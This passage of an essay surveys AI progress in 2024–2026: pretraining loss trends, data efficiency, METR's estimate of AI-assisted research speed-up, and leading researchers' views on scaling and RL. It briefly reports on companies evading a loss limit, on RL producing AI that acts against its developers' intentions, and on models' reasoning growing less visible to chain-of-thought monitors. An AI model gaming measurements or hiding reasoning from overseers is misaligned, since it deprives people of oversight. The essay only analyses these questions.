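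Such a recovery would explain both the slow growth before February and the fast growth after it. gw doesn't insist that this account is right, but argues that Cotra and Denain should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations. It has some support in OpenAI's data, where GPT-5.5, from 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier. Some of the early gains in 2026 therefore only brought the company's main models back to a level it had already reached with a bigger, more expensive model.

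If gw is right, the loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog and its spare compute. That hadn't happened by November, when OpenAI's internal model had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. But gw expected several rounds of scaling, so one more improvement is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check, since a stall at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at another company. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki's. It begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's index of overall ability. Each company measures loss on its own code,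 so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the losses themselves. One sharp drop at Anthropic is a hint that pretraining was speeding up more widely, but later models will be better evidence.

### Better data and better recipes

A company can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the efficiency gains from publicly known methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They then trained models at several levels of compute, combining recipes and datasets from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

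They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They couldn't use loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its own training data. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ calculations, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, compared with 3.7 times more compute for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

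Improvements in the data and in the recipe hardly depended on each other. A statistical model that adds a fixed contribution for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. This makes it much easier to divide credit between them than between pretraining and RL, which make each other more effective. Multiplying the two gains gives about a 44-fold improvement over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

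Data quality probably mattered more than quantity in this experiment. A run of 10¹⁹ calculations needs only about 6 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, and the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. That collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, a trained classifier picked the pages most likely to improve a model from a much larger part of the web.

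The leading companies' models may depend less on careful filtering. GPT-3 used about 32,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and a big model has room to learn from mediocre text that would displace something more useful in a small one. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. An experiment with small models misses nearly all of that benefit. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which companies now use widely and which may determine whether data can keep improving once the web's text runs out.

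If OpenAI's methods had improved only 1.9-fold a year, its compute would have had to grow about 26-fold a year to make up the rest of a 50-fold increase. So the company probably either applied several years of improvements at once, as gw suggests, or found new ones much faster than public researchers used to.

Large improvements in pretraining efficiency seem to have been available. Magic, a company that builds coding agents, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $500,000. A second run, ten times larger, cost about $4 million and beat every public base model on Magic's loss tests. Magic estimates that the same result would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. The company's chart shows results on private code, and its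 recipe may be less efficient for other text.

### Whether the loss figures can be trusted

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, whose estimates of the returns to RL were pessimistic, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of how the company measured it. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI used the same test set for all the models, so an unusually hard sample would have raised every model's loss. A small sample is a bigger problem if the newer models' training data happened to include code that closely resembles it.

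Ord also objected to the use of code, because companies have been emphasizing code more in training and their models might become much better at predicting it without improving as much at anything else. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued, also mentions the share of code in the training data as a likely source of gains. If OpenAI raised that share sharply in early 2026, its loss on code would have fallen faster even if its pretraining in general was not improving any faster.

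Ivanov's comparison of 19 reasoning models with public weights provides some evidence against this objection. He measured their base models' losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and his estimate of how fast ability rises at a fixed loss hardly depended on which kind he used. So code isn't generally a misleading test. But the sample didn't include OpenAI's models, and one company could have changed its mix of data more abruptly than the others.

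Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are a separate problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced another with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. For example, if the old tokenizer cuts a file into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 360. If the new one cuts the file into 360 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the average loss rises to 1.00.

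It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904, measured with 5% fewer tokens, would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, a real improvement over GPT-4's 0.91. In that case, some of the standstill after GPT-4 came from how loss was measured, and METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration is too high.

The change can't explain the drop in 2026, though, because GPT-4o came out almost two years earlier. Companies could avoid the problem by reporting loss per byte instead of per token, as Magic does. Ivanov's losses are also adjusted for the tokenizer.

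### What pretraining loss misses

Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out much of the AI progress between 2023 and 2025. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's AECI against GPT-4o's 127, with almost no change in loss, and much of that lead came from RL.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what pretraining could do in the same period without reasoning training. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher. At that rate, the loss would have to fall by about 0.06, to about 0.84, to match o3's gain through pretraining alone. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from one pair of models whose later training may also have differed. But it suggests why OpenAI put so much effort into RL in 2025. Its main models then went about three years without a drop that large.

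The team behind GPT-4.5 nonetheless trusted loss more than benchmarks as a guide to progress, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. The team thought of pretraining as compression and expected small improvements in loss to bring disproportionately large improvements in what a model can do. The model with a loss of 0.76 may support this, because its loss was only 0.12 lower than GPT-4.5's and it was much better at mathematics. But companies also did far more RL in the time between the two models, so it is again hard to tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from RL.

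Kaplan agrees that loss is useful to researchers because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has three objections to using it as a limit that companies promise not to cross, and these also bear on how much of AI progress loss measures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the objections in some detail.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from RL. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

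Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a limit by changing how they train a model, which can raise its measured loss without making the finished model any weaker. For instance, a company might leave some code out of the training data until after the official measurement, then add it during mid-training.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

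That last objection assumes companies could make up for weaker pretraining with more RL. Ivanov estimates that ability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as the best models improve (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), which suggests they could only partly do so. If the same held for the leading companies, stopping all progress in pretraining loss would slow AI progress by about half at most. This assumes that RL would keep improving models at the same pace even if the base models stopped getting better. Progress from RL might slow down, since better-pretrained models gained more from RL in the chess experiments, or speed up, because companies would shift their effort from pretraining to RL.

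### Reasoning without writing it down

Pretraining was also improving the reasoning a model does inside the network, without writing out a chain of thought. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. The pretraining loss therefore mostly measures what a model can work out before it writes the next token.

Predicting text often directly rewards a model for calculating internally. If a document contains "347 × 28 = 9,716", a model in pretraining has to predict the digits of the answer immediately after the equals sign. It can't write out the multiplication first, so to give those digits a high probability, it has to have memorized the answer or do at least part of the calculation internally. The same applies to a line of code that depends on what a function fifty lines earlier returns.

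*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models' ability to reason without written steps rises closely in line with improvements in pretraining. This fits how models are trained, since they can write out their steps before answering in RL on checkable problems but not in pretraining.

The finding gives Pachocki's view some support that benchmark scores can't, because a finished model's score combines both kinds of reasoning. If a better base model can solve, without writing out its reasoning, a problem that took an older one a thousand tokens, then better pretraining can replace some inference compute and lower the cost of using a model. Difficult proofs still have far too many steps for that, so the faster pretraining of 2026 probably made long chains of thought more productive rather than unnecessary.

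### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems also help build their successors, which makes it harder to credit progress to one kind of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

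METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. By these estimates, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The evidence for these figures is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Both a doubling and a much smaller acceleration are plausible.

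nostalgebraist, who suspects a delayed effect of reasoning RL instead, points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because they weren't yet good enough. The two views may be closer than they seem, because METR also thinks that other factors probably played a larger role than AI assistance in late 2025, when Anthropic's progress first sped up. They disagree mainly about what has kept the pace high since.

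Larger models could explain part of the apparent acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-sized line. The scores then fit a sudden jump with Mythos, a larger family than the earlier Opus models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace, but not this combination. If dprkay is right, AI assistance accounts for less of the acceleration. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between when a new model becomes available inside the company and when it affects later models, which would make a sudden effect of AI assistance less likely.

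Gains from AI assistance are hard to credit to pretraining or RL alone. Coding agents owe much of their reliability to RL, but researchers can use them to improve anything, including pretraining. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent could filter the data in a hundred different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best filter. The next model would then have a lower pretraining loss, although the company might not have found the improvement without RL.

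Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, like the one AI has already produced in mathematics. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year.

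## Where researchers placed the centre of the field, 2024 to 2026

Pachocki's optimism about pretraining contrasts with a well-known prediction by Ilya Sutskever, his predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, who told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." Over the next two years, other prominent researchers argued that learning from experience, learning from video or some undiscovered method would matter more than predicting text. Most of them worked for, or went on to found, companies with a stake in which method mattered most.

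### Sutskever on running out of text

Sutskever's reason, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, was that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as much text. Without more text, a bigger model helps only a little. The Chinchilla formula predicts that an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.04 lower than a model with 750 billion weights if both were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is less than Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, but the small predicted gain shows why he was worried.

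*OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change* reports that Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further. His prediction was also less of a reversal than it seemed. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, he said in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* that scaling had driven much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and that things would now change a little because large training runs needed more time and infrastructure.

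The best reply to Sutskever is that companies can get more out of the same internet, as Patel and Han's experiments with newer datasets suggest. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, so pretraining clearly wasn't finished. But Sutskever's phrase "as we know it" allows for pretraining to continue with a new recipe, so it's hard to say what result would have proved him wrong.

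### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In April 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", proposed that agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into an era of simulation, when reinforcement learning (RL) mastered games, an era of human data, and a coming era of experience. They concede that the era of human data brought a generality that game-playing programs never had. But they argue that human data is running out where it is most useful and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, whereas an agent's own experience gets better as the agent does.

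Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the world as well. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, while someone who eats it can report the result. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, a network could turn their heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The user could correct the network when it rewards the wrong thing, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

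AlphaProof had human proofs to start from and a checker that could run as often as needed, which such an agent would lack. If the fitness reward depends on a month's change in heart rate, one user provides 12 results a year. Matching the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would take about 440,000 users a year, and their heart rates would also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's advice. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still collect that many results, so the idea might work, but it suits some rewards much better than others.

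### Yao on why RL began to work

The same month, Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025) gave nearly the opposite explanation for the success of reasoning models. Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on the algorithm. OpenAI then tried to turn the whole digital world into environments. It solved Dota, but it never came close to building an agent that could use a computer, and skills learned in one domain didn't transfer to another. Yao thinks the missing ingredient was the priors, which came from pretraining on language.

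Pretraining alone wasn't enough. In 2019 Yao used GPT-2 as the starting point for an agent that played text adventures. The agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game and was no better at the next one. He noticed that people do well at a new game because they can think before acting. They might reason, for instance, that a dungeon is dangerous and they should find a weapon first.

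In classical RL, letting an agent think looks like a terrible idea because it adds endless useless options, but pretraining gives a language model knowledge of which thoughts are worth having. Yao compares the problem to choosing between boxes. If one of two boxes holds $1 million and the other is empty, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With 98 more empty boxes, it is worth $10,000. But someone who has seen many such games might know enough to pick the right box half the time, which would make the choice worth $500,000 again, however many empty boxes there are.

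Yao concludes that "RL finally generalizes" and that the algorithm may be the least important ingredient. The claim about the algorithm fits the experiments in which RL could build on a skill only after some earlier exposure to it. The claim about generalization is more doubtful, because R1's RL improved its contest mathematics far more than its software engineering. Companies also still pay for separate environments for many kinds of work, which they would need less if skills transferred easily.

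### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton went much further in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that a language model has no real goal. In his view, it learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. He adds that the model doesn't change when a user's response is completely unexpected.

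Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton on his podcast, gave the standard reply that pretraining gets a model to answer some questions correctly, and RL can then teach it from experience. He added that the models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of known rules is very different from finding out how the world behaves.

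Sutton also argued from history. He said a system could in principle begin with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but in practice researchers who began that way got locked into that approach and lost to more scalable methods. "The Bitter Lesson" makes the same argument, though Sutton called that lesson an observation about 70 years of AI that needn't hold for the next 70. Coding agents are already a partial counterexample, because they start from human text and then use RL to learn from the results of running programs.

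Sutton's objection that models stop learning is harder to answer. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said pretraining and post-training were both fine, and that the big disagreement was that developers don't let a model learn after that.

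The technical obstacle is called catastrophic forgetting. If a developer updates the whole network on one new example, the update damages what the network already knew. Normally, training changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = −α gᵢ

where gᵢ is how steeply the loss rises with that weight and α is a step size that all the weights share. Sutton and Javed want to give each weight its own step size, αᵢ, and have the network learn these as well. Most would be tiny. If one weight has a step size of 0.01 and another has 0.000001, the same slope moves the first 10,000 times as far, so a new lesson would change mainly the weights that can safely change. They would also keep adding fresh random units to the network, so that it doesn't run out of material for learning new things.

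Javed says developers can't simply apply this to an existing model, because the step sizes have to be learned from the start. Sutton hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years. Meanwhile, as a workable substitute, companies can put new information in the prompt or regularly retrain the model on users' data, as Cursor does with its autocomplete. Javed accepts the Cursor example as continual learning but considers it very inefficient for teaching a model something specific.

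### Karpathy and Sutskever on what RL gets wrong

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving AI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is terrible, but that everything before it was much worse. He objected that a single reward at the end strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. In the example about the divisors of 360, the reward likewise strengthened the second attempt's initial mistake.

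Over many attempts, such errors tend to cancel out. Suppose half of 100 attempts succeed, and a wrong turn appears in 30% of the successes and 50% of the failures. Training reinforces the wrong turn 15 times and discourages it 25 times, so it becomes less likely overall. Karpathy's criticism is therefore mostly about inefficiency, like Ord's calculation of how little a model can learn from one pass-or-fail result.

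A month later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever proposed reducing the waste with a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. DeepSeek had found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning, but Sutskever thought this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He added that RL could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

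Sutskever was more concerned that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They score very well on difficult tests, yet a coding model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second, bring back the first. He compared two students, one who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice and another who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said today's models are like the first student, partly because researchers design RL tasks with the tests in mind.

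Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He didn't think that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He cited human learning as evidence that a better method exists. Evolution, he argued, might explain why we see and walk so well, but not why we learn mathematics and programming quickly, since our ancestors did neither. He said he had ideas about the underlying principle but couldn't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

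People may be proof that more efficient learning is possible, but AI may not need it. A company can afford to give a model a thousand times as much practice as a person if the practice is cheap, and it can then run as many copies as it likes. Sutskever also softened his position, clarifying that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can do more without the missing ingredient than many people expected, but they don't refute his clarified position.

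### LeCun, Amodei and Hassabis

LeCun, who had ranked reinforcement learning last in his 2016 cake analogy, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that would build world models. He thinks text contains too little about the physical world for a language model to reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever replied in the interview that the teenager already has excellent vision, and recalled that he could recognize cars at five. V-JEPA 2 shows that LeCun's approach can control a robot arm, but world models have so far contributed little to reasoning or programming.

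The leaders of the big AI companies were more hopeful about existing methods. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that RL was improving steadily with scale, as pretraining had. He saw the two as parts of one approach and thought that models might not need continual learning to do most jobs. Around the same time, Hassabis wanted to push scaling as far as it would go because he thought it would be at least a key component of general AI, but he suspected that general AI would also need one or two more breakthroughs.

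The objection to Amodei's view is that steady returns may be limited to the tasks companies train on. Hassabis's position is less likely to be proved wrong but less informative, because it fits both a quick success from scaling and a long wait for a breakthrough.

### Which question each of them was answering

Researchers largely agree on what caused the gains up to 2024. Silver and Sutton credit human data with making AI general. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language. Yao said that RL finally works, but considered pretraining the most important factor in making it work. The disagreement about past gains is mainly over the reasoning models that followed. Kaplan stresses how much ability rose with almost no change in pretraining loss, while Pachocki stresses the pretraining those models were built on.

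Claims about what is improving fastest soon go out of date. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That was consistent with OpenAI's pretraining losses, which had hardly moved since GPT-4, but within a year those losses were falling quickly. Anyone who quotes the essay against pretraining today is therefore relying on an assessment of the field in 2025.

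Researchers mainly disagree about what would be enough for general AI. Sutton, LeCun and Sutskever all say that current language models lack something essential. Sutton wants systems that never stop learning, LeCun wants models of the physical world, and Sutskever wants better generalization. Of the three, only Sutton sees RL as the foundation. Sutskever has criticized current RL, and LeCun has long wanted to use as little of it as possible, so a count of "critics of language models" would group together people who disagree about RL.

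Sutskever and Pachocki can also both be right, since pretraining could be improving rapidly and still never produce a model that learns as efficiently as a person. Even Yao and Sutton share a concern, which Sutton would call a lack of continual learning. Yao complains that tests treat every task as separate, whereas a software engineer gets better at working on a project as she becomes familiar with its code. He writes that models lack the long-term memory to do this and that researchers lack tests that would reward it.

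### The AAAI survey

The best-known survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose panel on the future of AI research published the results in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence.

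The respondents weren't a random sample of AI researchers, so the margin of error of about four points that a random sample would have doesn't apply. People at the companies that train the largest models were probably underrepresented, which matters because those companies had results that academics couldn't see.

We also can't infer from the survey what researchers think of RL. Respondents could have counted RL on checkable tasks either as a current approach or as the new idea that scaling needed. DeepSeek had published R1 only two months before the report came out, so many respondents may have been thinking mainly of bigger pretraining runs. Amodei could reject the majority view and Sutton could accept it, even though both expect a lot from RL.

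### Money, jobs and interests

Where researchers choose to work and whom investors choose to fund also indicate what they expect. Several leading figures in RL founded companies in 2026. Kahn reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). By March, its first funding round was reported at around one billion dollars, which the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) calls the largest ever for a European start-up. Thore Graepel, another creator of AlphaGo, founded Metis Reasoning, which aims to stop models from making things up and agents from overstepping their instructions (Butcher, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, 2026).

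These sums reflect investors' confidence in the founders as much as in their methods. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025 for ideas he wouldn't describe in public. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a new company, Discovery Loop, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Plato is a much clearer bet on training agents by practice, because it builds simulated workplaces for them. It raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026), a 75th of what Discovery Loop raised.

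The established companies also spend far more than most newcomers can. In the Sutskever interview, Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. That is more than Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence had reportedly raised between them. Sutskever replied that the large companies divide their computing power among many projects, and that a new idea doesn't need the largest possible experiment. He pointed out that the transformer needed no more than 64 GPUs.

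Within the established approach, work has clearly moved towards RL. More than half of Scale AI's training work involved it by early 2026, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a "transformed appreciation for RL's potential in language models". Silver and Sutton graph RL's share of the field's effort and computation over time, with a peak in the era of simulation, a dip, and a predicted rise, but the graph illustrates their argument and contains no measurements. It would also be difficult to measure RL's share by counting conference papers by topic, because a paper on GRPO is about both RL and language models.

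Nearly everyone quoted here has a commercial interest. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that sell language models. According to *The Second Half of AI*, Yao was working at OpenAI when he wrote that its recipe would crush most new methods. Sutskever, LeCun, Silver and Sutton need investors to believe that the existing approach is missing something. Sutton mentioned during the Sequoia Capital interview that he had talked that day with his hosts, who are venture capitalists, about investing.

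These interests probably affect how strongly people argue more than which side they take. LeCun and Sutton took their positions long before either had a start-up to fund. LeCun was arguing for prediction from video in 2016, and Sutton has worked on learning from experience for decades. Sutskever is harder to judge because his public views changed around the time he left OpenAI.

### Who changed their mind

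Sutskever had been one of the strongest supporters of scaling. He gave two main reasons for changing his view, that the supply of text is finite and that models do much better on tests than in ordinary use. He didn't name a particular experiment. Yao changed his view earlier, after he saw his GPT-2 agent fail to transfer from one text game to the next. He concluded that agents needed to reason in words before acting.

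Karpathy made the quickest reversal. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop", and two months later he was describing them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", as the podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts. Coding agents had become more useful to programmers in the meantime. His new view of the products is compatible with his criticism of RL, since a wasteful training method can still produce a very useful agent.

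Wiblin had seen wider opinion change almost as fast. He recorded a video about why many experts had come to expect general AI later than they had a year before, but opinion was already shifting back by the time he published it. He found the new evidence of faster progress impressive but less decisive than it first looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.
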